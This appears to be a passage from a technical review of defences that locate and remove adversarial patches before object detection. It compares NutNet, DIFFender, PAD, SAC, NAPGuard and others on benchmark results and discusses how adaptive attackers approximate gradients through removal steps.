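Lin and colleagues report that, averaged over their tests, NutNet raised AP from 49.3% to 72.6% under hiding attacks and cut the AP of falsely detected objects from 80.1% to 2.0% under appearing attacks. For YOLOv2 on Inria, the objectness patch of Thys and colleagues reduced person AP to 31.0%, and NutNet raised it to 78.0%, compared with 84.7% on clean images. In videos of the printed patch, NutNet cut the share of frames in which the attack succeeded from 83.0% to 0.7%.

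At five patch sizes, person AP with NutNet was within four points of person AP with a plain grey square in place of the patch. At the largest size, AP was 34.4% with NutNet and 33.4% with the grey square. Most of the AP that NutNet failed to recover was therefore lost because the patch covered the person.

The choice of thresholds is a trade-off between the two kinds of attack. With $\kappa_1 = 0.04$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.1$, a patch designed to look like a person to YOLOv2 had no effect, but AP under a hiding attack was 64.8%. With $\kappa_1 = 0.20$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.3$, AP under the hiding attack rose to 79.4%, but AP for the false person was 45.7%. Higher thresholds erase less, which spares real people but also leaves more of the false person visible. A middle setting of $\kappa_1 = 0.12$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.2$ worked well against both attacks, with an AP of 78.6% under the hiding attack and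 only 1.4% for the false person.

The mask doesn't always have to cover the whole patch. When Lin and colleagues erased a random half of the pixels in a hiding patch, YOLOv2's person AP rose from 21.8% to 72.2%. This may help explain why NutNet gave the best protection in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark despite only average accuracy at finding patches. But random erasure breaks up the pattern everywhere, so a mask that covers one solid half could leave more of the attack working. The attacker also hadn't optimised this patch to survive partial erasure.

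### Areas that a diffusion model restores inconsistently

DIFFender, by Kang and colleagues, replaces the small autoencoder with Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise. Kang and colleagues first tried to clean the whole picture by adding noise and then removing it with the model, but the patch remained when they added a little noise, and the scene lost its structure when they added a lot. At a noise ratio of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model restored most of the scene well but not the patch, and its restorations of the patch differed from one another.

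DIFFender uses these differences to locate the patch. It adds noise to the image and denoises it once with a text prompt, such as "adversarial", and once with an empty prompt. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the two results, the mask is

$$\hat M = \text{Binarize}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(x_a^i - x_b^i\big)\Big),$$

with $m = 3$ repetitions to reduce the effect of chance. Full denoising takes many steps, so DIFFender uses a single blurry step for locating and saves the full process for filling the hole. It also smooths and slightly enlarges the mask.

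Kang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why patches stand out. A patch may be more complex than anything in the model's training photographs, or it may be an ordinary sticker in a place where it doesn't belong. The second reason suggests an advantage over NutNet, because a model that processes the whole picture could detect that a dog patch is out of place even if each 13 × 13 block of it looks like ordinary fur. But a real sticker on a car would be out of place in the same way, as would any object that was rare in the model's training photographs.

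The full version of DIFFender does learn from attacks. Kang and colleagues replace the words in its prompts with learned vectors, which they tune on eight attacked images with the correct patch masks. As printed, the loss for the mask is

$$L_{CE} = -\sum_i M_i \log \hat M_i.$$

This loss term penalises patch pixels that DIFFender misses but not clean pixels that it marks by mistake, so a mask over the entire image would reduce the term to zero. Two further terms discourage such a mask by comparing the restored image with the clean one.

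Kang and colleagues tested image classification and face recognition, not object detection. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, extended DIFFender to infrared images of pedestrians, where an attacker wears heat-insulating material that creates dark or light spots. They selected 128 images from LLVIP, a dataset of visible and infrared photographs, in which the detector found the person with high confidence. An attack succeeded if that confidence fell below 0.5. The table gives the share of people that each detector missed, in per cent, under two attacks called AIP and UAP:

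| Detector | Defence | No attack | AIP | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 0.0 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| YOLOv3 | DIFFender | 7.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | None | 0.0 | 86.7 | 78.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | DIFFender | 5.5 | 17.2 | 19.5 |

These are large reductions, though DIFFender also made the detectors miss 5% to 7% of people when there was no attack. The other defences compared were general image filters, such as JPEG compression, none of which targeted patches. In most cases, about half of the attacks still succeeded against the best of these filters. The results are also little evidence of how DIFFender would perform on ordinary colour photographs, where both scenes and patches have much richer texture.

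Without adaptation, DIFFender works poorly on infrared images because Stable Diffusion learned mainly from visible-light pictures. After the original version processed clean infrared images, YOLOv3 missed 42.2% of the people in them. Wei and colleagues reduced this to 7.0% by learning an "infrared" word for the prompts from ten infrared pictures and by adding two loss terms for infrared images. The infrared word helped more in the restoration step, where the model had been adding visible-light content to the image, than in locating patches.

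### How far these methods are patch-agnostic

Jing and colleagues call PAD patch-agnostic, meaning that it works whatever the patches' appearance, shape, size, number or location. The comparison with SAC, a trained segmenter, gives this claim good support. On five of their six naturalistic patches, PAD covered at least half of the patch in 31% to 75% of cases, while SAC did so in less than 2%.

Some of the other methods still depend on knowledge of existing attacks. Lin and colleagues chose NutNet's block size based on published patches, which were usually at least a thirtieth of the image's height. A smaller patch, or one made of scattered pieces, could fill less of each block. Jing and colleagues found that Jedi's default settings worked poorly and had to retune them for some patches, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do.

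Tuning DIFFender's prompts on eight attacked images, all from one attack on classifiers, raised Inception-v3's accuracy against that attack from 76.4% with empty prompts to 88.3%. Accuracy against three other attacks rose by between 4 and 7 points. The tuning therefore also helps against unfamiliar patches, though less than against the kind used for tuning.

Naturalistic patches are the hardest for these methods to handle. NutNet raised YOLOv2's AP against one from 63.7% to 70.8%, still well below the clean score. With YOLOv4, NutNet lowered AP against a naturalistic patch from 87.7% to 85.1%. DIFFender raised Inception-v3's accuracy against natural-looking stickers from 39.8% to 53.5%, compared with 91.4% on clean images. Even PAD raised YOLOv5's mAP against one naturalistic patch, P1, only from 36.0% to 42.0%.

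These results suggest that the methods depend less on which patches a developer has collected and more on how well an assumption about patches or clean scenes holds. This can suit a defender who expects new attacks. Before use, a segmenter needs tests on unfamiliar patches, while Jedi or DIFFender also needs tests on clean images from the actual camera, since a change of scene can cause errors even without an attack.

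Researchers are still looking for better properties by which to locate patches. ODDR (2025) treats patches as statistical outliers and reduces the information in the areas where it finds them. *PatchBlock* (2026) presents a lightweight defence for embedded devices, which have little computing power. *AntiStyler* (2026) masks pixels with a "random" style that it associates with attacks, then uses spatial filters to improve the mask and remove noise. Its stated aims are to do less harm to clean images and to run fast enough for real-time detection. Noisy patches plausibly have a random style, but naturalistic patches may not.

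## How the defences compare on the same patches

Published results for removal front-ends are hard to compare because each team chose its own patches, detectors and images. Zheng and colleagues ran nine front-ends and two certified defences on a shared set of attacked images. Most of their tests use attacks that hide people from the detector.

### The patches and the images

Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs of people at random from the test sets of Inria and COCO. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and applied each to 1,000 images, for a total of 94,000. In the hiding attacks, every labelled person wears the patch. The attacker knows everything about the detector but ignores the defence, except in a separate test of adaptive attacks.

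Eight of the methods attacked all 11 detectors and produced 88 of the patches. The other five produced six patches: two for a cloak, one for a T-shirt, one circular, one dog-shaped and one appearing patch.

Several of the eight main attack methods are closely related. Three are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch, and two are versions of one repeating-texture attack. The other three are the objectness patch of Thys and colleagues and two naturalistic patches that look like dogs, one made with a GAN and the other with a diffusion model. An average over all eight favours NAPGuard because it was trained mostly on T-SEA patches.

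### Detection of people under attack

The table gives AP@0.5 for the "person" class, in per cent. The mean covers the hiding attacks and all 11 detectors, and the lowest score is for the worst combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | AP on clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 s |
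| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.5 s |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.8 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| Z-mask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.4 s |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12 s |

NutNet has the highest mean, but the top three means are within 0.6 points of one another. NAPGuard did best on five of the detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. NutNet's main advantage is that its lowest score is almost nine points higher than NAPGuard's lowest.

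The undefended mean of 30.74% is too low, which makes the defences look more helpful than they are. Zheng and colleagues also report undefended AP separately for five of the eight main attacks: 36.57%, 44.41%, 33.89%, 73.48% and 71.23%. Even if the other three attacks had cut AP to zero, the mean over all eight would be 32.4%, so the 30.74% can't be an average over the same attacks and detectors. The defended means don't have this problem. SAC, for example, averages 60.96% over the five attacks, almost the same as its mean in the table.

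Over those five attacks, AP averages 51.92% without a defence. SAC therefore raises AP by about 9 points, rather than the apparent 30 in the table. NutNet and PAD each raise it by about 25.

The lowest scores in the table leave out the cloak and T-shirt patches, which were harder for several defences. Zheng and colleagues report that person AP on the cloak patch was 64.14% with NutNet, 59.04% with PAD and 52.21% with NAPGuard. With the other six defences, it ranged from 42.07% (Z-mask) to 4.17% (SAC).

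SAC's assumption of one patch per image explains little of its poor performance, judging by a smaller test with T-SEA patches. With YOLOv3 as the detector, SAC's person AP was 61.92% with one patch in the scene, 58.51% with two and 57.33% with three. Without a defence, AP fell by about as much, from 32.20% to 27.14%.

### Clean images and running time

SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, the three defences trained on patches, lowered AP on clean images by at most 0.02 points. A front-end can preserve clean AP by telling patches from ordinary content or by rarely marking anything. SAC's clean AP equals the undefended AP to two decimal places on every detector, but given how many patches it missed, this is probably partly because it rarely marks anything.

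The other six defences lost between 1.3 and 6.2 points on clean images, and the loss varied by detector. NutNet lowered YOLOv7's clean AP from 95.58% to 87.20%. Under attack, YOLOv7 scored 63.66% with NutNet, lower than the 65.14% Zheng and colleagues report without a defence.

If most images contain no patch, a defence's loss on clean images can outweigh a small advantage under attack. NutNet scores 0.59 points higher than NAPGuard on attacked images but 3.27 points lower on clean ones. If the two scores are weighted by how often each kind of image occurs, NutNet has the higher average only when more than about 85% of the images contain a patch. A defender who cares mostly about the worst attack might still prefer NutNet.

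Some of the defences are too slow for live video. At ten images a second, a defence has 0.1 seconds for each image, and only SAC, Ad-YOLO and NutNet are that fast. PAD takes about half a minute per image, which Zheng and colleagues consider a limit on its practical use. NAPGuard might be easy to speed up by removing its blurring step, which may take much of the time and adds little accuracy. Its YOLOv5 network is already fast.

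### Why the best masks don't give the best protection

NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches much better than any other defence's. Attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, even though its masks were only average.

On T-SEA patches, PAD's and SAC's masks had almost the same IoU with the true patches (23.88% and 21.22%), but person AP was 73.55% with PAD and 48.79% with SAC. Zheng and colleagues looked at the masks and found that SAC's tend to be small and stay within the patch, while PAD's spread into the background. Both errors lower IoU, but only SAC's leaves part of the patch in the image.

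Zheng and colleagues used two versions of the score to separate these errors. One pools the pixels of all images before computing IoU, so large patches dominate it. The other computes IoU for each image and averages the results. If a defence perfectly marks a patch of 10,000 pixels in one image and misses a patch of 100 pixels in another, the pooled score is 99% and the average is 50%. SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet had higher pooled scores, which suggests that they find large patches better than small ones. The other defences had higher averages, which Zheng and colleagues attribute in PAD's case to large areas of background in the mask.

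Zheng and colleagues observed that larger patches were easier to locate than smaller ones, but person AP after the defence was lower. A larger patch hides more of the person, and more of the attack remains wherever the mask misses part of the patch.

They conclude that researchers should judge a defence by the AP of the attacked objects. That makes sense for comparing finished systems, but mask accuracy is still useful for comparing one defence's results across attacks. NAPGuard gained 43 and 40 points of person AP on the two attacks where its masks were most accurate, and 8 and 3 points on the two where they were least accurate.

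### Naturalistic patches

SAC did not help against the GAN-generated dog patches. Person AP was 73.48% without it and 73.47% with it. But these patches lower AP by only 19 points from the clean average of 92.70%, compared with 56 points for T-SEA, so any defence has less to recover. The next table therefore gives the percentage of the lost AP that each defence recovered, calculated from the benchmark's averages.

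| Patch | SAC | PAD | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | DIFFender | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 22 | 66 | 35 | 76 | 20 | 56 |
| Repeating texture | 30 | 59 | 41 | 49 | 32 | 74 |
| Thys and colleagues | 31 | 59 | 40 | 69 | 30 | 65 |
| Dog from a GAN | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 | −31 | 37 |
| Dog from a diffusion model | 1 | 62 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 47 |

By this measure, PAD handled naturalistic patches nearly as well as ordinary ones. NutNet's performance dropped somewhat, and that of SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and DIFFender dropped the most. DIFFender lowered AP on the GAN-generated dogs by 5.97 points, about as much as it did on clean images (6.15), so it may have damaged the scene without removing much of the patch.

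An attacker who only wants to hide a person would still choose an ordinary patch, because the patch that left person AP lowest was an ordinary one for all six defences. With SAC, person AP was 48.79% for the ordinary T-SEA patch and 73.47% for the naturalistic dog patch, which SAC missed. However, people nearby are less likely to notice a naturalistic patch.

### Testing the data-distribution explanation

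Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding naturalistic patches to unfamiliarity rather than high-frequency detail. They cite the Fréchet Inception Distance between patch types as part of their evidence.

The distances in their supplement support this for two of the three detectors they analysed. Among patches made against Faster R-CNN, the three ordinary types are 57 to 75 apart, while the naturalistic ones are 149 to 173 from the ordinary ones. For Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, the ordinary types are 61 to 97 apart and the naturalistic ones are 107 to 137 from them.

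YOLOv2 doesn't fit this pattern. For that detector, the GAN-generated dog is only 90 from T-SEA, while the repeating texture, an ordinary patch, is 163 away. Zheng and colleagues name the texture as an exception, but it is also their best evidence, because it is unfamiliar without looking natural. If natural appearance were the whole problem, the texture should have been easy to defend against, but with NAPGuard protecting YOLOv2, person AP was only 47.48% on the texture, compared with 72.87% on T-SEA. These scores also depend on how strong each attack was without a defence.

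Distance alone explains NAPGuard's masks less well. Averaged over the three detectors, the diffusion-model dog is farther from T-SEA than the GAN-generated dog is (149 versus 120), yet NAPGuard located it better, with an IoU of 35.01% versus 10.59%. NAPGuard had also trained on two GAN-generated dogs, though they appeared in only a small share of its images. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty, and something else about the GAN-generated dogs seems to add to it.

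The disagreement with NAPGuard is also narrower than it first appears. Wu and colleagues argued that naturalistic patches are hard to detect partly because they look like ordinary pictures. Their other reason, that the patches vary widely because there are so many natural objects to imitate, is already an argument about training data.

### Retraining on more varied patches

Zheng and colleagues tested the same explanation more directly in a retraining experiment that covered three defences and used 60% of the benchmark's images. The table shows person AP before and after retraining, in per cent.

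| Patch | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 51.82 → 71.61 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 83.61 → 86.31 |
| Dog from a GAN | 70.03 → 76.86 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 78.96 → 85.42 |
| Dog from a diffusion model | 68.50 → 76.48 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 71.37 → 85.71 |
| Cloak (not in training) | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
| T-shirt (not in training) | 34.27 → 64.47 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

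After retraining, NAPGuard did about as well on the two naturalistic dog patches as on T-SEA, so a defence can learn to detect these patches. But retraining included these patch types, so the first three rows don't show how the retrained defences would handle a different naturalistic patch, such as one of a bird.

The cloak and T-shirt patches are a better test of generalisation. Most of SAC's 67-point gain on the cloak doesn't require the new dataset, APDE. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on GAP, which has only 25 patches, it reached 63.19% on the cloak. Even a modest variety of patches seems to have made up for much of the weakness in SAC's original training data. The larger dataset mattered more on the T-shirt, where AP reached 45.06% after training on GAP and 64.47% after training on APDE.

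Ad-YOLO gained only four points on the cloak from the same data, so varied patches don't help every design equally. The two held-out attacks include only three patches in total, a small sample for drawing conclusions about unseen attacks.

SAC's result on the cloak also raises the headline average, an improvement of 15.09 points across 21 combinations of defence and patch. The median improvement is 8 points.

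### Printed patches

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with an iPhone 16 Pro, at distances of three, six and nine metres, at five levels of light and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. This gave 540 frames, or 18 per patch. The attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera straight on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The attack is probably also strongest at these angles, so the lower AP may not mean the locators were less accurate.

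Most defences that worked on digital patches, including NAPGuard and LGS, also worked on printed ones. PAD was the exception. It found and removed the printed patches, but it also tended to mark people as patches, and it fell behind many other defences. The digital benchmark probably overstates how well PAD works, because PAD's recompression step is less effective on printed patches than on digital ones.

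PAD did better in other physical tests. *DisPatch* (2025), which proposes a defence that regenerates images with a diffusion model, compares NutNet and PAD in several real environments. Attack success rates ranged from 3% to 27% with NutNet and from 0% to 40% with PAD, and PAD had the lower rate in four of the six sets of results. In three example photographs from APRICOT, PAD found every patch, SAC found one and Jedi found none. The conflicting results for PAD suggest that its performance depends on the scene, and neither test is large enough to show how often it erases people.

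### How far the ranking carries over

Some of the defences in the benchmark differ from their published versions. DIFFender's public code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues rebuilt parts of it from the paper, which may partly explain its last place. For LGS, they kept the step that locates dense edges but replaced the smoothing with a filled mask, because smoothing wasn't enough to disable modern patches. The 71.58% is therefore the result for a stronger defence than the original. Z-mask may also have had an advantage, since it took its clean-image statistics from the Inria and COCO test sets.

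The ranking covers person detection, almost always with a patch that has clear borders. Zheng and colleagues leave attacks printed across clothes or cars to future work. In 2026, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* compared LGS, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard on both patches and adversarial textures of this kind, using rendered human models for some tests.

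Resolution may be a more serious limit. All the benchmark images are 416 × 416 pixels, while many cameras produce much larger ones in which pedestrians are small. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tests NAPGuard and PAD on such images, using patches made against YOLOv2. NAPGuard's AP for detecting the patch was 99.46% on Inria but 43% to 58% on four high-resolution datasets, because it drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch. PAD often found little or none of the patch and sometimes marked buildings behind pedestrians instead. The paper attributes the good results on Inria to training on that dataset, but this can't explain PAD's good results, because PAD doesn't train on patches.

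Wang and colleagues offer an explanation, signal dilution, that would also apply to PAD. A defence that compares each region with the whole picture can miss a tiny patch among the other textures in a large scene. Their front-end, APEX, first runs the detector at a very low confidence threshold, such as 0.1, and collects every box that might contain a protected object. It then searches each box separately, so a small patch fills more of the area being analysed. They report better results than three earlier removal defences, including on tiny patches and on patches that blend into the background. APEX only searches boxes that the detector returns, so it could miss a patch that pushes a person's score below even the low threshold.

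## Attacks aimed at the removal step

Most of the benchmark scores were measured against attackers who know the detector but ignore the front-end. An adaptive attacker designs the patch to defeat both, and *PBCAT* warns that existing defences may fail against such an attacker. The evidence on how badly they fail is contradictory. SAC lost one point of mAP in its designers' own adaptive test, but Zheng and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences.

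### What an adaptive attacker wants

Let $F$ be the front-end, which takes an image and returns it with any suspected patch overwritten. The adaptive attacker looks for the patch that makes the detector's loss largest after $F$ has run:

$$\hat P = \arg\max_P\ \mathcal{L}\big(h(F(A(x,l,P))),\,y\big).$$

A patch can defeat the removal step by evading the locator, at least in part, so that its remaining pixels mislead the detector. It can also make the locator mark the wrong area, so that the removal step blanks out a pedestrian. This second attack can work even if none of the patch's own pixels reach the detector. SAC's shape completion could make this attack worse, because it can expand a few wrongly marked pixels into a much larger blacked-out square.

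Some attackers add up two separate goals instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{esc}}.$$

The first term rewards the patch for misleading the detector, the second rewards it for going unmarked, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Saha and colleagues used an objective of this kind to fool their patch-recognising network. This objective directly guides the attacker towards patches that the front-end fails to mark, but not towards patches that make the front-end erase an object.

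### Why thresholds block gradients

To improve a patch by gradient steps, the attacker needs to know how a small change to each patch pixel would change the loss. A front-end that blanks the patch cuts off this information. If it fills with black, pixel $i$ of its output is $\hat x_i = x_i(1-M_i)$, and a small change to pixel $x_j$ affects it by

$$\frac{\partial \hat x_i}{\partial x_j} = (1-M_i)\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial x_j} \;-\; x_i\,\frac{\partial M_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

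For a marked pixel, $1-M_i$ is zero, so the first term disappears. The other term depends on the mask's derivative. A segmenter marks pixel $i$ when its probability $p_i$ exceeds 0.5, so $M_i$ jumps from 0 to 1 at that point and is flat everywhere else. Its derivative is therefore zero away from the jump, and the other term disappears too. Once the mask covers the whole patch, the gradient is zero at every patch pixel. This alone can make a defence look robust, even if the segmenter's probabilities are all 0.51 and a tiny change would unmask the patch.

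Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which PatchZero uses in its second training stage, avoids the problem by computing the gradient with a smooth substitute for the blocking step. The simplest substitute for a threshold is the straight-through estimator, which treats the threshold's output as equal to its input. It replaces $\partial M_i/\partial x_j$ with $\partial p_i/\partial x_j$, so the attacker can see which changes would make the segmenter less confident.

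Xu and colleagues used a sigmoid instead in the PatchZero paper. They believe this gives a stronger attack than the straight-through estimator in SAC's tests, but they didn't compare the two. It isn't obvious that they are right, because a sigmoid is steep near the threshold and almost flat far from it. If its steepness is 10, its slope at a probability of 0.99 is about a thirty-fourth of its slope at 0.5. The sigmoid therefore concentrates the attack on pixels close to escaping removal and provides little gradient for pixels that the segmenter marks confidently, while the straight-through estimator gives every pixel the same weight.

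A cruder form of BPDA treats the entire front-end as if it returned the image unchanged. This works well against mild filters such as JPEG compression, whose output is close to their input, but badly against a front-end that blanks the patch, because the gradient then contains no information about how changing the patch would change the mask. Adaptive attacks can therefore differ greatly in strength.

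### SAC against its designers' attacks

Liu and colleagues used the straight-through estimator against SAC and the cruder approximation against three image filters: JPEG compression, spatial smoothing and Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS). The table gives mAP@0.5 (%) for 100 × 100 patches. The non-adaptive attacker considers only the detector.

| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, non-adaptive | COCO, adaptive | xView, non-adaptive | xView, adaptive |
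|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

The three filters lost nearly all of their benefit against the adaptive attack. On COCO, LGS raised mAP by 20.8 points against the non-adaptive attack but by just 1.5 points against the adaptive one. SAC's gain fell only from 30.6 points to 29.6.

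*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) had already broken LGS on ImageNet classifiers, along with another defence called digital watermarking. Digital watermarking masks unusually dense regions of a classifier's saliency map, and had a reported accuracy of 63% against patches covering 2% of the image. In both cases the attacker only had to include the preprocessing step when optimising the patch.

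SAC is harder to attack in this way because shape completion adds more thresholds after the segmenter's. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the attack:

- The strongest used the straight-through estimator at every threshold, but didn't try to get a gradient from the search over tolerances.
- Another version approximated that search as well. With most settings of the search this made the attack weaker, and with none did it make the attack much stronger.
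- The third replaced one of the thresholds with a smooth function, log-sum-exp. Liu and colleagues worried that the straight-through estimator would spread its signal over every square that might cover a pixel, including the ones that shape completion had rejected. The smooth version did worse anyway, probably because the attacker was then optimising against something slightly different from the real defence.

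A one-point drop could mean that SAC is robust or that all three attacks were weak. There is some evidence that the attacks weren't weak. Adaptive attacks of the same kind cut mAP to 18.7% when the front-end was the plain segmenter, so the approximate gradient carried enough information to defeat a segmenter trained without self adversarial training.

However, the attack in the test closely resembled the one used in that training. Both used projected gradient descent, with 200 steps of size 0.01, on patches with unrestricted colours at random locations. The goals differed, since the training patches attacked only the segmenter, but the test is still most informative about attacks similar to those used to train SAC.

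### PatchZero against its designers' attack

PatchZero lost more performance than SAC did, even though it had been trained on adaptive patches. Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero on object detection with Pascal VOC and on two image-classification datasets. The classification tests used projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. All figures are percentages.

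| Test | No defence | PatchZero, non-adaptive | PatchZero, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, mAP@0.5 | 10.9 | 66.1 | 60.0 |
| Pascal VOC, mAP@0.75 | 6.7 | 43.8 | 35.5 |
| RESISC-45, accuracy under PGD | 3.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| RESISC-45, accuracy under AutoPGD | 1.7 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet, accuracy under PGD | 14.35 | 75.60 | 55.46 |
| ImageNet, accuracy under AutoPGD | 9.40 | 76.80 | 70.02 |

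On ImageNet, AutoPGD did more damage than PGD when there was no defence, but against PatchZero the adaptive version of PGD lowered accuracy by 20 points and adaptive AutoPGD by only 7. Part of the reason may be that the PGD attacker could use the full range of colours, whereas the AutoPGD attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3. But on RESISC-45, with the same limits on each attack, AutoPGD was the stronger attack. Testing a defence with one attack on one dataset therefore doesn't show how much further a better choice of attack would have lowered accuracy.

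For the VOC test, Xu and colleagues used plain PGD with the limit of 0.3 and a fixed step of 0.1, so each step changes a pixel by a third of the maximum allowed. Steps that large are enough to defeat an undefended detector, but they are a coarse way to optimize a patch that must also evade a segmenter. The 60.0% therefore probably overstates how well PatchZero would perform against a more careful attacker.

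The RESISC-45 results also show that a patch can work even when the mask misses only a small part of it. Under adaptive AutoPGD, PatchZero's locator still marked 98.8% of patch pixels, yet accuracy was 10.8 points lower than with perfect masks. All the patches were the same size, so the locator can't have missed the entire patch in more than about 1.2% of the images. Most of the additional errors must therefore have come from patches that the mask covered almost completely. Lin and colleagues found that erasing a random half of an ordinary hiding patch removed most of its effect, but an adaptive attacker can tune the patch to work through whatever pixels the mask leaves uncovered.

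In both sets of experiments, adaptive patches aimed at detectors looked more structured than ordinary patches, which tend to resemble random noise. A locator trained only on ordinary patches has therefore not been trained on the kind an adaptive attacker would use.

### Attacks by other researchers

*Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) gives a general description of front-ends like these. There, an image is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from the same source as the detector's ordinary images. An ideal front-end would turn any input into an in-distribution image while changing it as little as possible. In these terms, a locator finds the out-of-distribution pixels and the filling replaces them with in-distribution ones. The front-end should leave a clean image unchanged, but it would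 also leave a harmful patch in place if the patch were in-distribution.

Feng and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have made simple filters, such as JPEG compression and blurring, largely ineffective. They consider it an open question how to test more complex front-ends properly.

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on such front-ends as part of their benchmark. Although the attacks could "substantially bypass existing defenses", defences that contain complex or random models were relatively robust, as were those that rely on universal properties of patches. SAC's segmenter is small and deterministic, and it was trained on examples to recognise patches, so SAC belongs to neither group.

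### Why the verdicts on SAC differ

SAC's designers, Liu and colleagues, used a type of patch that is stronger in theory than the one Zheng and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues optimised each patch for a single image and location, while Zheng and colleagues used universal patches, which have to work across many images. An image-specific attacker can always reuse a universal patch, so the best image-specific patch is at least as effective. In practice, though, 200 optimisation steps on one image may not find a patch as good as one optimised over many passes through a whole dataset.

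The attackers also pursued different goals. Liu and colleagues increased Faster R-CNN's entire training loss, which adds up errors in box position and class from both of its stages. An attacker can raise that sum while barely affecting mAP, for example by making an already wrong detection more confidently wrong. The attacks in the benchmark usually have the narrower goal of lowering the target object's confidence score, which determines whether the detector reports the person.

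The scores also measure different things. Liu and colleagues averaged over all of COCO's classes and put one patch at a random place in each image, where it often touched no object. The benchmark scores only the "person" class and puts a patch on every labelled person. A patch on a person's chest can plausibly succeed with only a few pixels exposed because it overlaps the boxes it has to suppress, while a patch in the corner of the image has to suppress boxes farther away.

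The most important difference is probably how far the patches were from SAC's training data. Many of the benchmark's patches, such as the cloak and the GAN-generated dogs, defeated SAC even though they weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knows this doesn't need BPDA and can instead use a kind of patch that the segmenter never learned to mark. Liu and colleagues' adaptive attacker started much closer to the training data, with the kind of patch that self adversarial training had covered most thoroughly. Retraining on more varied patches made SAC far better against the cloak patch, but that patch wasn't designed to evade the retrained segmenter, so the improvement doesn't show that SAC would resist an adaptive attack.

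The results conflict less than they seem to, because one attack can miss a harmful patch that another finds. SAC's 44.0% is therefore only an upper limit on its mAP against the worst patch of that kind. Establishing a lower limit would require a proof, which certified defences aim to provide.

### Missing gradients and randomness

PAD and DIFFender both fit Zheng and colleagues' description of the more robust defences. PAD looks for two properties that Jing and colleagues consider inherent to patches, and uses a large segmentation model for the final outline. DIFFender uses a diffusion model with random noise. Kang and colleagues also report that DIFFender stays robust under adaptive attacks on classifiers. In both cases, a weak attack could produce the same result.

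PAD is difficult to attack with gradients because many of its steps block them. JPEG compression rounds its values, the 80% rule is a threshold, the clean-up step deletes and fills whole areas, and each region from the segmentation model either counts as a patch or doesn't. An attacker who wants gradients has to optimise the patch against a differentiable approximation of these steps, and the result may not work on the real PAD. If it fails, PAD may be robust, or the approximation may have been poor. SAC's own tests include a small example of the second case, in which replacing a single threshold with a smooth function was enough to weaken the attack.

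DIFFender creates a different problem. It adds fresh noise $\omega$ each time it runs, so the attacker has to maximise an average over that noise:

$$\hat P = \arg\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(h(F(A(x,l,P);\,\omega)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

A patch that works against one draw of the noise may fail on the next. An attacker can address this by averaging the gradient over many draws at every step, but this is slow. In the benchmark, DIFFender took about 12 seconds per image. At that speed, a 200-step attack on a single image would take 40 minutes with one draw per step and almost seven hours with ten, not including the time to compute gradients. PAD is slower, taking nearly nine hours for one pass over 1,000 images. A researcher with limited computing time is likely to stop the attack early, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

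Making an attack require a lot of computation offers some protection, because real attackers have limited resources. But an attacker only has to compute a universal patch once to put it on thousands of shirts, while the defender must run the removal step on every image the camera takes.

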